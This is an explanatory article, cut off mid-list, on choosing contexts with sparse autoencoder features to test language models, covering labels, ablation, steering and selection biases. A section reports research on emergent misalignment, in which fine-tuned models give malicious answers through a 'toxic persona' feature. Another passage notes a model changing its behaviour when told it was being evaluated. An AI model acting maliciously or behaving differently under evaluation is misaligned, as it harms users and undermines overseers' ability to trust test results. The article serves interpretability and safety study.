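# Using sparse autoencoder features to choose contexts for testing a language model: active sets, inactive control sets and their biases

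## Sparse autoencoder features and the comparison of active with inactive contexts

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It represents that activity using thousands or millions of separate units, called features. Many features are active on a recognisable kind of text, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge or bugs in computer code. Researchers collect contexts in which a feature is active and contexts in which it is inactive, run the model on both groups, and calculate the difference between the average results. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing which contexts go into each group.

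### From the residual stream to a short list of features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. For every token it holds a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back in:

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + \text{output of layer } \ell$$

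This running total is the residual stream, a term that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Later layers use what earlier layers have added to it. Some layers also move information between tokens, so the vector at a word reflects the text that came before it. For example, the vector at "bank" differs between a text about rivers and a text about loans. In the comparisons described here, a context therefore means a stretch of text together with the token position at which the researcher reads the vector.

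The individual numbers in the vector rarely mean anything on their own. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, superposition, in which models represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of neurons. A concept then corresponds to a direction in the space of vectors, and the autoencoder is meant to find such directions.

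It takes one vector $x$ from a fixed layer and a single token position. The first half, the encoder, computes an activation for every feature:

$$a(x) = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned matrix with one row per feature, $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a list of learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of the results to zero. There are many more features than there are numbers in $x$. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the vector:

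$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i a_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$, and the activation $a_i(x)$ is the weight on that direction. The set of directions is called the dictionary. Since most activations are zero, the weighted sum of directions has few nonzero terms. In a hypothetical example from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), the sum at the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me" might consist of directions for "personal pronoun", "indirect object" and "playing sports".

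The rebuilt vector is never quite the original. The remainder is the error term, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and adding it back gives an exact identity:

$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i a_i(x)\, d_i + e$$

Training reduces the squared length of $e$ while keeping few features active, in many versions by penalizing the activations. It does not use a predefined list of concepts.

The reconstruction error can be large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the vectors, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced GPT-4's own vectors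 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature autoencoder. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's training compute.

Autoencoders differ in which features $\sigma$ sets to zero. ReLU, the oldest choice, zeroes a feature whenever its raw score (its entry in $W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}$) is negative. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU autoencoders, which give each feature its own learned positive threshold and zero every score below it. Gao and colleagues use TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest scores at each token and zeroes the rest.

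These rules give "inactive" slightly different meanings. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the score for an absent concept tends to be low but is not always negative, so ReLU leaves some weak false positives. TopK keeps only the $k$ highest scores at each token, so a score that is kept at one token can be set to zero at another where more features score highly. A zero from a TopK autoencoder may therefore mean only that $k$ other features scored higher.

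### Labels, and three things they run together

A feature such as number 31,164,353 needs a label before a reader can interpret its activation. Most labels come from inputs. A researcher collects the texts that activate the feature most strongly and describes what they share. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains how another language model can write this description instead. Shu and colleagues also describe labels that come from outputs, which list the words that the feature's direction most promotes as the model's next token. A feature's input and output labels need not agree, since the first describes what activates the feature and the second describes what the feature makes the model more likely to write.

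Labels based on a feature's top examples tend to be too narrow. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet were nearly all on references to the bridge, but Templeton and colleagues found weaker activations on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues recall a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" still scored highly. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a label as a hypothesis about the feature, which seems right.

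The word "feature" adds to the confusion because it has meant both the unit in the autoencoder and the human idea that the unit is supposed to capture. *A is for Absorption* (2024) therefore calls the unit a "latent" and keeps "feature" for the idea. The more common usage, which calls the unit a "feature" and the idea a "concept", works equally well as long as writers distinguish the two. The model's behaviour is separate from both the unit and the idea.

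A feature for errors in code illustrates the difference between concept, activation and behaviour. Templeton and colleagues found that it fired when a Python function contained the misspelled variable "rihgt". It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. The concept is a bug in code, which is in the text whether or not a model processes it. The activation is a number that the autoencoder computes from the model's vector. The behaviour is what the model writes next. The tests so far connect the concept with the activation, and Templeton and colleagues say that they do not establish an effect on behaviour. To show such an effect, they forced the feature to a high value while the model processed bug-free code, and the model produced an error message for a nonexistent bug.

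Any of these links can fail while the others hold. The feature may be inactive when a bug is present, it may activate on something that only looks like a bug, or it may activate correctly every time without affecting the output.

### The basic difference

The design itself takes four steps. Pick a feature and read its activation $A$ in many contexts. Where the interesting unit is a whole question or sentence, a common choice is the highest activation over its tokens, as in the work of Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*. Then put the contexts in which $A$ exceeds a threshold $t$, often zero, into the active set, and draw an inactive set from contexts in which the feature is off. Measure some behaviour $Y$ in both. Finally, subtract:

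$$\Delta = E[Y \mid \text{active}] - E[Y \mid \text{inactive}]$$

$E$ is the average over the contexts in a set, and $\Delta$ is the measured effect. $Y$ can be anything that can be expressed as a number, such as whether the model refuses, whether its answer is correct, or the probability it gives to a certain word.

Suppose a feature is labelled "medical symptoms" and the behaviour of interest is hedging, meaning that the model's next sentence contains a phrase like "may" or "it is possible that". The model hedges in 420 of 1,000 active contexts and in 150 of 1,000 inactive ones. The measured effect is 0.42 − 0.15 = 0.27, with a standard error of about 0.02 if the contexts are independent, so chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap this large.

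But many other explanations are possible. Texts about symptoms contain more questions and more worried people than the average text, and the model may hedge in response to those. How well the comparison rules these out depends on whether the inactive contexts are chosen at random, chosen to resemble the active ones, or copied from the active ones with the symptoms removed.

Some researchers reverse the comparison, splitting the contexts by behaviour and looking for features whose activation differs. *Dr. No* (2026), on getting models that answer questions about images to abstain when they should, ranks features by their mean activation when the model abstains minus their mean activation when it answers. It splits contexts by whether the model abstained rather than by whether the question has an answer, because the model does not always abstain on questions that have no answer.

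If the feature counts simply as on or off, $Y$ is yes or no, and the inactive set is everything in the corpus where the feature is off, a short identity ties the two directions together. Let $q$ be the share of contexts in which the feature is on and $p$ the share in which the behaviour occurs. Then

$$q(1-q)\,\big[P(Y \mid \text{on}) - P(Y \mid \text{off})\big] = p(1-p)\,\big[P(\text{on} \mid Y) - P(\text{on} \mid \text{not } Y)\big]$$

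since both sides equal the covariance of the two. The differences always share a sign, but their sizes can be far apart. If the symptom feature is on in one context per thousand, the 27 points of the example become about 0.2 points in the backward comparison. A search that ranks features by the backward difference will tend to pass over rare features, including rare features that mark large changes in behaviour.

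### What the comparison is for

Researchers put the design to work on three questions, and the same subtraction answers them with very different degrees of authority.

The most modest question is whether behaviour differs where the concept is present. *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses features similarly to compare two language models. It takes up to 50 words that activate a feature most and keeps the feature only if the models' probabilities for those words differ enough. The feature only has to pick out the right texts, not to cause anything. If it picks them out correctly, the difference is a fact about the model's behaviour on such texts.

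The design can also test the label. In that case, $Y$ is 1 if a reader finds the concept in the text and 0 if not. If the label is good, $Y$ averages near 1 in the active set and near 0 in the inactive set. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade activating texts against the proposed labels of several features, and texts with strong activations matched well. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present. A low average in the inactive set does not show that it fires reliably, because a rare concept will be rare among inactive contexts even if the feature misses most of its occurrences. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues rank three kinds of evidence for a label. Selected activating examples are weak support, correct predictions on unseen positive and negative texts are stronger, and tests on texts that nearly fit the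 label are stronger still.

It is harder to tell whether the feature causes the behaviour, because active and inactive contexts differ in many other ways. To test this, researchers change the feature's activation inside the model, run the remaining layers, and compare the output with the unmodified model's output on the same text.

### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes the feature's contribution from the vector. In the form that *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses, here for a single feature, the edited vector is

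$$x' = x - a_i(x)\, d_i$$

Steering adds some amount $\alpha$ of the feature's direction, whether or not the feature was active to begin with:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

Nourbakhsh and colleagues write ablation and steering as one operation, $x' = x + (c - a_i(x))\,d_i$, where $c$ is the activation the researcher wants the feature to have. Setting $c$ to zero ablates the feature, and setting it above the current activation steers with it. Templeton and colleagues steer by fixing $c$ at the same value for every token, sometimes at ten times the highest activation they had seen in the autoencoder's training data. Ablation changes nothing at a token where the feature is off, since $a_i(x)$ is already zero there.

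All these edits leave the error term $e$ in place. The explainer by Hussein and colleagues describes a simpler method that changes the activation, runs the decoder and replaces the original vector with the result, which discards $e$. Lamsiyah and colleagues object that the measured effect then mixes the effect of the edit with the damage from poor reconstruction. That damage may not be small, since $e$ contains a third of the variance.

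A feature's activation strength is often a poor guide to how much intervening on it changes the model's output. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence that it could complete only by working out the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five whose ablation most weakened the answer, "Sacramento", but they ranked only 97th and 70th by activation strength. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between activation and ablation effect was only 0.12.

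A first-order approximation explains why. For a small edit, the change that ablation makes to an output $Y$ is roughly

$$-\,a_i(x)\;\big(d_i \cdot \nabla Y\big)$$

where the gradient $\nabla Y$ records how fast $Y$ changes as each number in the vector changes. The activation is only one factor in this product. A feature can be strongly active and point in a direction to which the output is almost indifferent.

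Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show the same thing for features that researchers find by association with a behaviour. Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that their observational method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. They say they chose this example after the fact, but the aggregate results agree with it. Across four pairs of model and autoencoder, when ablation had an effect, the gradient estimate predicted its direction correctly in 91 to 97 percent of cases. Predictions from the observed association between activation and output were correct in 17 to 35 percent. This is partly because those predictions used only the activation at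 the last token, so they implied no effect for a feature that is active earlier in the sentence but inactive at the end.

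## How features have been used to find where models behave differently

The simplest way to look for weak spots with features needs one model and a benchmark, a standard set of questions with a score for each answer. A benchmark's average can hide a topic on which the model does badly. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, therefore calculate a separate score for each feature $i$:

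$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\sum_q m_q\, s_{i,q}}{\sum_q s_{i,q}}$$

Here $m_q$ is the model's score on question $q$, from 0 to 1, and $s_{i,q}$ is the feature's average activation over the question's tokens. Questions that strongly activate the feature count most, and those that don't activate it are ignored.

In tests on ten benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, scored badly on features labelled as polite refusals, cooking times, palindrome-checking code and the addition sign. The scores were stable, with a standard deviation of only 0.014 across 100 repeats of the analysis, each leaving out a random fifth of the questions.

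But a stable score can still be misleading. The formula has no inactive set, and Bohacek and colleagues concede that a feature may score low because it is active on the hardest questions. If the addition feature is active on calculations with many steps, its low score is not evidence that the model is bad at addition. Testing whether the model is bad at addition would also require equally hard questions on which the feature is inactive.

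### Two models on the same words

Comparing two models on the same text deals with part of this problem, since both models face the same hard passages. Lindia Tjuatja and Graham Neubig do this in *BehaviorBox*. They took about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and academic papers, and recorded the probability that each of two models gave to every word, given the text before it. A third model, Longformer, supplied 768 numbers describing the word in its context. The autoencoder's input for a word $w$ joins all of these:

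$$x_w = (e_w,\; p_{w,1},\; p_{w,2})$$

where $e_w$ is Longformer's description and the other two entries are the probabilities.

Unlike the autoencoders described so far, this one receives nothing from inside the two models being compared, but its input does include their probabilities. These are only two of the 770 input numbers and would normally have little influence on training, so Tjuatja and Neubig scaled them up until they made up 70 percent of the input's magnitude. At 90 percent, three fifths of the features never activated, and features often grouped words by the gap in probability, regardless of meaning.

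Even at 70 percent, the gap between the models partly determines which words activate a feature. A feature labelled "conditional 'were' after 'if you'" may actually respond to the cases of "were" that one model predicts better, and the cases where the models tie may fall under another feature. The gap on the feature's top words then partly reflects how those words were selected, a form of the circularity that comes from choosing features and measuring their effects on the same data. An unbiased estimate of the gap for the construction would require a separate search for every "if you were" in the corpus.

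They compared models from two open families, Llama 2 and OLMo 2, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The larger models were better at rare spellings and dialect. When "would" was spelled "wood", for example, the larger OLMo model typically gave the word nearly five times the probability that the smaller one did, although the median difference in probability was only 0.03.

Llama 2 7B Chat predicts the corpus much worse overall than its base model. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, is 13.9 per word against 9.9. Yet 17 of the 26 features in this comparison favoured the chat model, including features for exclamation marks after emotional statements and commas before a name in dialogue. The number of features is a poor measure of how many distinct differences there are, because the dictionary contains near-duplicates. Eight of the nine features that favoured the base model concern either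 credits to libraries and archives or double commas in old parish registers.

Comparing models of equal size from the two families produced the most features, even though the models had almost the same perplexity. Many of these features were about tabs and other whitespace, and some may come from differences in how the two families split whitespace into tokens. Tjuatja and Neubig warn that combining token probabilities into word probabilities can add noise when models split text differently.

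Their best evidence comes from an outcome that the autoencoder never received. They generated text freely with the two 13-billion-parameter models, kept 500 texts from each, and counted eight strings that they expected, based on the features, one model to use more. Six differed significantly in the predicted direction. One of the other two, the "morrow" of "to-morrow", did not occur in the sample, but in a larger set of 5,000 texts it appeared 20 times in Llama's texts and never in OLMo's.

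### What models write

Features can also describe the differences between collections of text directly. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) pass every document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record each feature's highest activation over the document's tokens. (Other ways of combining activations across tokens can give a different active set.) This gives 65,536 numbers for each document, each of which they usually reduce to on or off. The reader does not have to be the model that wrote the document, so one autoencoder is enough to compare the answers of any number of models. However, the features describe only the text, not the internal activity of the model that wrote it.

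To compare two collections $A$ and $B$, they subtract the shares of documents in which a feature is on:

$$d_i = P(i \text{ on} \mid A) - P(i \text{ on} \mid B)$$

This is the reversed comparison, which groups documents by source and measures the feature. With more than two collections, they subtract the highest share among the others. They then write new labels for the 200 features with the largest differences, and a language model turns these into at most ten hypotheses. Finally, another language model judges whether every response has the property in each hypothesis. The frequencies they report for models come from this judge, and the features are used only to choose which properties it checks.

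They first tried the method on collections with known differences: descriptions of films from different genres, and answers that a model had written in different tones. GPT-5 rated how well each of the top five features matched the true difference, giving 1 for the same, 0.5 for related and 0 for unrelated. The average was 0.75 for films and 0.8 for tones. Some features matched the true difference, while others were only close to it. For an "organized" tone, for example, one top feature was about transitions between questions and answers in educational material.

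They then applied the method to real models. On 1,000 chat prompts, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often (by 20 percentage points) and invited further interaction more often (by 46 points) compared with nine other leading models of the time. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved coding problems with and without a notice that it was being evaluated. With the notice, structured thinking was 19 points more common and formal definitions in an academic tone 18 points more common.

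Two alternative methods used language models from the start, asking them to list differences between pairs of responses and then summarizing or clustering the lists. The features led to hypotheses with larger verified differences on average, and they used fewer tokens:

| Comparison | Features | Language model, summarized | Language model, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several leading models | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
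| A fine-tuned model and its base | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| With and without a notice of evaluation or deployment | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The saving is largest when comparing many models because the feature values can be reused, while the alternatives have to process the responses again for each new pair.

The same on-or-off values also show which features occur together. Jiang and colleagues look for pairs of features that co-occur much more often than expected by chance but have largely unrelated labels, such as French text and emojis. In the training data of Tülu 3, an open chat model, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompts co-occurred with a feature for "hope" in the responses, because many answers to mathematical questions contained the phrase "I hope it is correct".

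That describes only the training data, so they wrote new prompts and varied the suspected triggers. Tülu 3 had learned the phrase. It used the phrase in response to questions with several parts and a named character, even when the subject was coding, and used it less often without those two properties. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from the same base model, never used it. Using features to form a suspicion and then testing it with prompts written for that purpose seems right to me.

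A third use is retrieval, which means searching for documents with a given property. The method picks features whose labels match the query and ranks documents by a weighted sum of those features' activations. On six collections of 10,000 texts, it generally matched or beat search with ordinary embeddings, the dense lists of numbers that search systems use to compare meanings. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", embedding search returned a text about loops, while feature search returned a text that was repeating itself. The method did best on chat data and other model-related text, which resembles the data used to train the autoencoder. Combining it with the best alternative worked better than either alone.

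### The same prompts before and after fine-tuning

In all these studies the behaviour is visible in the text or in the scores. A team at OpenAI instead compared feature activity inside two versions of a model. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, begins to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

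Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of examples of bad advice or insecure code. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same 44 prompts, such as "hey I feel bored", and calculated how much the average activation of each of 2.1 million features changed over these prompts:

$$\Delta_i = E[a_i \mid \text{fine-tuned}] - E[a_i \mid \text{original}]$$

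Since the prompts are identical, the fine-tuning can explain the difference. But fine-tuning changes many things at once, so a large $\Delta_i$ only makes a feature a candidate for testing. They steered the original model with each of about 1,000 features that had large increases.

The strongest of the ten features that stood out, called the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that ask a model to play a character without rules. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Its increase in activation also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

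The features are numbered by the size of their increase, which is only loosely related to their effect. The toxic persona feature is number 10, and the other nine range from 31 to 573. A researcher who examined only the five features that increased most would have missed all ten.

The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Wang and colleagues suggest this could be an early warning. It might be, but a feature that responds to bad advice in general rather than to malice would give the same result. The researchers also say their case was easy because they already knew the behaviour, a model could grade it, suitable prompts existed, and the fine-tuning was brief.

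In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. As the control, they subtracted the activity of a model fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, instead of the original model's activity. Fine-tuning on any medical text may shift features for medicine, and these shifts should largely cancel when both models have had medical training.

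The main result held up. Features for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's rules), sarcasm and manipulation became more active in the misaligned models, and features for refusal and empathy became less active. But even with the better control, most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no apparent connection to alignment. The team picked about 30 candidates per model by reading their labels, and one in five of these produced misalignment when added to an aligned model. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning.

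Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 randomly chosen features from the same top 200. At the best strength that kept the answers coherent, random features gave average misalignment rates of 0.06 to 0.2 percent in three of the models, against 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the features picked by label. A feature's rank by increase did not correlate with its steering effect in any of the four models. So a feature's label helped predict its effect, unlike the size of its increase, even though most of the features picked by label had no effect.

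### Keywords, probes and judges

These findings don't show that features are the best way to pick contexts once a researcher knows which concept to look for. A keyword search takes less compute. The researcher can also train a probe, a simple classifier that recognises a concept from the model's vectors, on examples labelled for that exact concept. Another option is to use a second language model to classify each text by whether the concept is present.

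Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *AXBENCH* on two sizes of Gemma 2, Google's open model. For each of four layers, they took 500 concepts from the labels of existing features and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. To make the test harder, some of the texts without the concept used a related word in a different sense. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text with the concept than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

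| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means (average vector with the concept minus average vector without it) | 0.942 |
| Trained probe | 0.940 |
| Language-model judge | 0.929 |
| Feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts with learned weights | 0.914 |
| Feature chosen by its label | 0.695 |

The last row should have favoured features, since each concept was the label of the feature being tested. The gap between 0.695 and 0.917 suggests that much of the problem is in the labels. With 144 labelled examples for each concept, Wu and colleagues usually found a feature that did far better than the one with the matching label. But anyone with that many labelled examples can also train a probe, which did slightly better still. The score for word counts is probably inflated, because texts that a language model writes on request tend to use predictable words.

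The results look worse when the concept is rare, as it usually is in a real corpus. Wu and colleagues added texts without the concept until about 1 percent of the texts contained it. They then measured F1, which combines the share of selected texts that have the concept with the share of texts with the concept that were selected. In one of the four settings, F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.28 for features chosen by label and from 0.92 to 0.71 for difference in means. An F1 of 0.28 could mean that four out of five contexts in the active set lack the concept and that the set misses half of the contexts that have it.

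Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used existing datasets instead of made-up texts: 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. Even a classifier trained on up to 128 features at once beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2 percent of the datasets. Using each feature's highest activation over the whole text, rather than its activation at the last token, raised this to 19.6 percent, but the figure fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes could use the whole text too. Features also had no advantage on average when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

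One of Kantamneni and colleagues' cases does favour a feature. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, a single feature for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote much more often than an ordinary probe did. A plausible reason is that the probe had learned errors from the labels, while the feature was learned without labels. However, the researchers add that the probe could also have led them to the labelling errors.

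Later results are somewhat more favorable to features. The retrieval tests by Jiang and colleagues are one example, although their best results used a language model to choose among the candidate features. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite several other papers from 2025 in which features compare better with the alternatives, especially on cost. They accept that features may be worse at detecting a concept that someone has already named. Their main argument, which does not depend on the papers they cite, is that the real strength of features is finding concepts that nobody thought to name.

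To train a probe for a concept, a researcher must first suspect that the concept matters. A dictionary of features provides thousands of candidates at once, which the researcher can rank by how strongly they are associated with an outcome. Peng and colleagues support this use of features mainly with a study that asked, among other questions, what makes people click on headlines and what separates the parties in speeches to the US Congress. Hypotheses from features were more often statistically significant than those from topic models or from prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. The same five researchers wrote that study, but comparisons by Jiang and colleagues provide some independent support.

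The search can only find what the dictionary contains. In the autoencoder that Jiang and colleagues used, about 4,000 of the 65,536 features had no label, possibly because its developer had removed many features for harmful content. Features of that kind could be the most interesting to someone looking for harmful behaviour.

If the reply is right, it also limits the role of features in a comparison. Peng and colleagues note that once a feature has suggested a concept, a researcher can have the texts annotated for the concept directly and no longer needs the activations. The active set then contains the texts that have the concept, including those the feature missed. A researcher who wants to know what the feature itself does inside the model still needs the activations, because ablating a feature has an effect only where that feature is active.

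## Choosing the active contexts

Anyone who does need the activations has to make five choices to build an active set from a feature: which corpus to search, how much text to give the model at a time, how high an activation must be to count, whether to measure it at one token or over a whole text, and which qualifying contexts to keep. The measured effect depends on all five, even when the feature, model and behaviour stay the same.

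### The corpus

A search can find a feature's active contexts only if the corpus contains them. For *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran 10 million tokens from RedPajama, a public collection of training text, through Gemma 2 9B. Each layer had a dictionary of about 131,000 features. On average, 30 percent of a layer's features fired at most 200 times (once in 50,000 tokens), and 15 percent never fired.

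Much of this came from the choice of text. On the Pile, another public collection that is closer to the autoencoders' training data, only 15 percent of features fired 200 times or fewer and 1 percent never fired, so a feature that looks dead in one corpus may be usable in another. Dictionary size matters too. In a smaller dictionary of about 16,000 features for the same model, roughly 10 percent of features fired fewer than 200 times on RedPajama, which suggests to Paulo and colleagues that the larger dictionary learned more features specific to its training data.

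A feature is harder to handle when it fires often enough, but mostly on text that hides what else it responds to. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Gemma Scope, Google's public set of autoencoders for Gemma 2. For this feature, number 1830 in layer 18 of the 2-billion-parameter model, the website Neuronpedia had 45 activating examples, collected from about 4.7 million tokens of the Pile. Most of them showed the English word "the".

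Liu and colleagues then gave the model 255,994 tokens, nearly its whole vocabulary, one at a time. Only 22 activated the feature, and none of these appeared in the stored examples. "InThe", as in a run-together web address or variable name, activated it most strongly, followed by "inthe" and the Italian "Nei", "Nella" and "Nel", which all mean "in the". The 22 also included related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. The feature seems to respond to locatives, words that say where something is, in several languages.

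A label that mentioned only the Italian forms scored perfectly in the test, because all the sentences written to activate the feature did so and none of the near misses did. Yet the stored examples show that the feature also fires on "the". A researcher who trusted the Italian label and collected active contexts from English text would mostly be measuring what the model does after "the".

Testing one feature on single tokens takes little compute and covers words that a small corpus may lack. However, a single token provides too little context for studying refusals or hedging, so these tests are better for finding out which kinds of text the corpus should include.

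### The interpretability illusion

Researchers met this problem with single neurons before autoencoder features became common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They treated each of the 768 numbers that its last layer produces for a sentence as a neuron, and looked at the ten sentences that activated a neuron most.

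In a corpus of Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and were about a historical event. In novels, they were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who looked at only one of these corpora would have confidently given the neuron a clear label.

To see how common this was, they had two annotators judge each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it held top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of neurons' top examples and in 14 percent of the random sets. But the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four corpora. Random directions gave patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82 percent of sets. A pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents anything in the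 model.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. Each corpus occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along any direction lie in a different part of the space for each corpus. Sentences with similar meanings also lie close together, so the furthest sentences tend to resemble each other. Finally, people see patterns easily. One annotator found an average of 1.6 patterns per set, and another found 0.56.

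Some directions did keep their meaning across corpora. Within a given corpus, a common word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for about a quarter of the neuron-word pairs tested. This held in all four corpora for 1.9 percent of pairs, which is small but far above chance.

The illusion may be weaker for autoencoder features than for BERT neurons, because features are zero on most text, while every sentence has some value on a neuron. The locative feature shows that it still occurs. As a remedy, Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets. For features, this means building the active set separately in two or more corpora and checking whether the measured effect is similar.

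### Context length and threshold

Context length can mean the length of the text the model reads or of the excerpt someone later looks at. The first affects the activations. When Paulo and colleagues increased the context from 256 tokens to 1,024, the length used in training, the share of features that never fired on RedPajama fell from 15 to 5 percent. Another feature that Liu and colleagues examined did not activate on any of the 255,994 tokens when each was given alone. When "Despite" came first, 39 of them activated it, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance".

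Paulo and colleagues show the labelling model 32 tokens at a time, and they expect poor descriptions of features that depend on longer stretches of text. Short excerpts can also cause problems in a behavioural comparison, because a feature that is active in a long document may be inactive in an excerpt from it. The researcher therefore has to measure the activation again on the exact text used in the test.

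The next step is to choose the threshold $t$. Zero is the simplest choice, but it includes every context where the feature is only faintly active. Setting $t$ to a fraction of the feature's highest activation makes the threshold comparable across features with different scales. But the highest activation depends on the corpus, and a single extreme token can raise the threshold for all the other contexts.

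A higher threshold gives a smaller active set with a narrower meaning. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a high threshold would select mainly contexts about the bridge, and a low one would select contexts about landmarks in general. Both thresholds are valid, but the resulting sets represent different concepts. Calculating the effect at several thresholds shows how much it depends on the threshold chosen.

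### One token or the whole text

A researcher can read the feature's activation at one token, often the last, or combine ("pool") its activations over the text, usually by taking their maximum or mean.

How to choose active contexts depends on how the feature's activity is spread across the text. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that write text to activate chosen features, distinguishes local features, which fire sharply on single tokens, from global ones, which can be active over a whole paragraph. A feature for French text is global. Suppose a local feature reaches 20 at one token of a 128-token text and is zero elsewhere, while a global feature stays at 2 throughout. The local feature has the higher maximum, 20 against 2, but the lower mean, 0.16 against 2. A threshold of 1 on the mean would miss the local feature.

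Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds of pooling when using features to classify texts in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing autoencoders, and found the mean slightly more accurate. This is about what one would expect, because their tasks included recognising the language of a document and the topic of a news article, which are properties of whole texts. The maximum is the more natural choice for a concept that may appear in a single word.

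The maximum has a drawback, though, which is that longer texts have more chances to contain an active token. If a feature fires on a share $f$ of tokens, and independently at each, the probability that a text of $n$ tokens contains at least one firing is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If a feature fires independently on each token with probability $f$ = 1 percent, the chance that it fires at least once is 19 percent in a 21-token text and 72 percent in a 128-token text. Real firings cluster, which makes the difference smaller, but the active set will still tend to contain longer texts than the inactive set. If the behaviour also varies with length, some of the measured effect will come from length. Cutting all texts to the same number of tokens before checking whether the feature fires removes this bias.

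### Top contexts, random contexts and weighted samples

A common feature may have thousands of qualifying contexts, far more than researchers want to label or run. They may keep only those with the strongest activations, sample at random, sample equally from each tenth of the activation range (the deciles), or sample with probability proportional to activation.

SAEBench combines several of these to test labels. The fullest description is by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, who applied the recipe to 90 autoencoders. It uses windows of 21 tokens: a central token and ten on either side. For each feature, it takes

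- 12 top windows, around the highest activations that do not overlap;
- 7 weighted windows, sampled in proportion to activation from the values below those peaks;
- 10 random windows from anywhere in the text.

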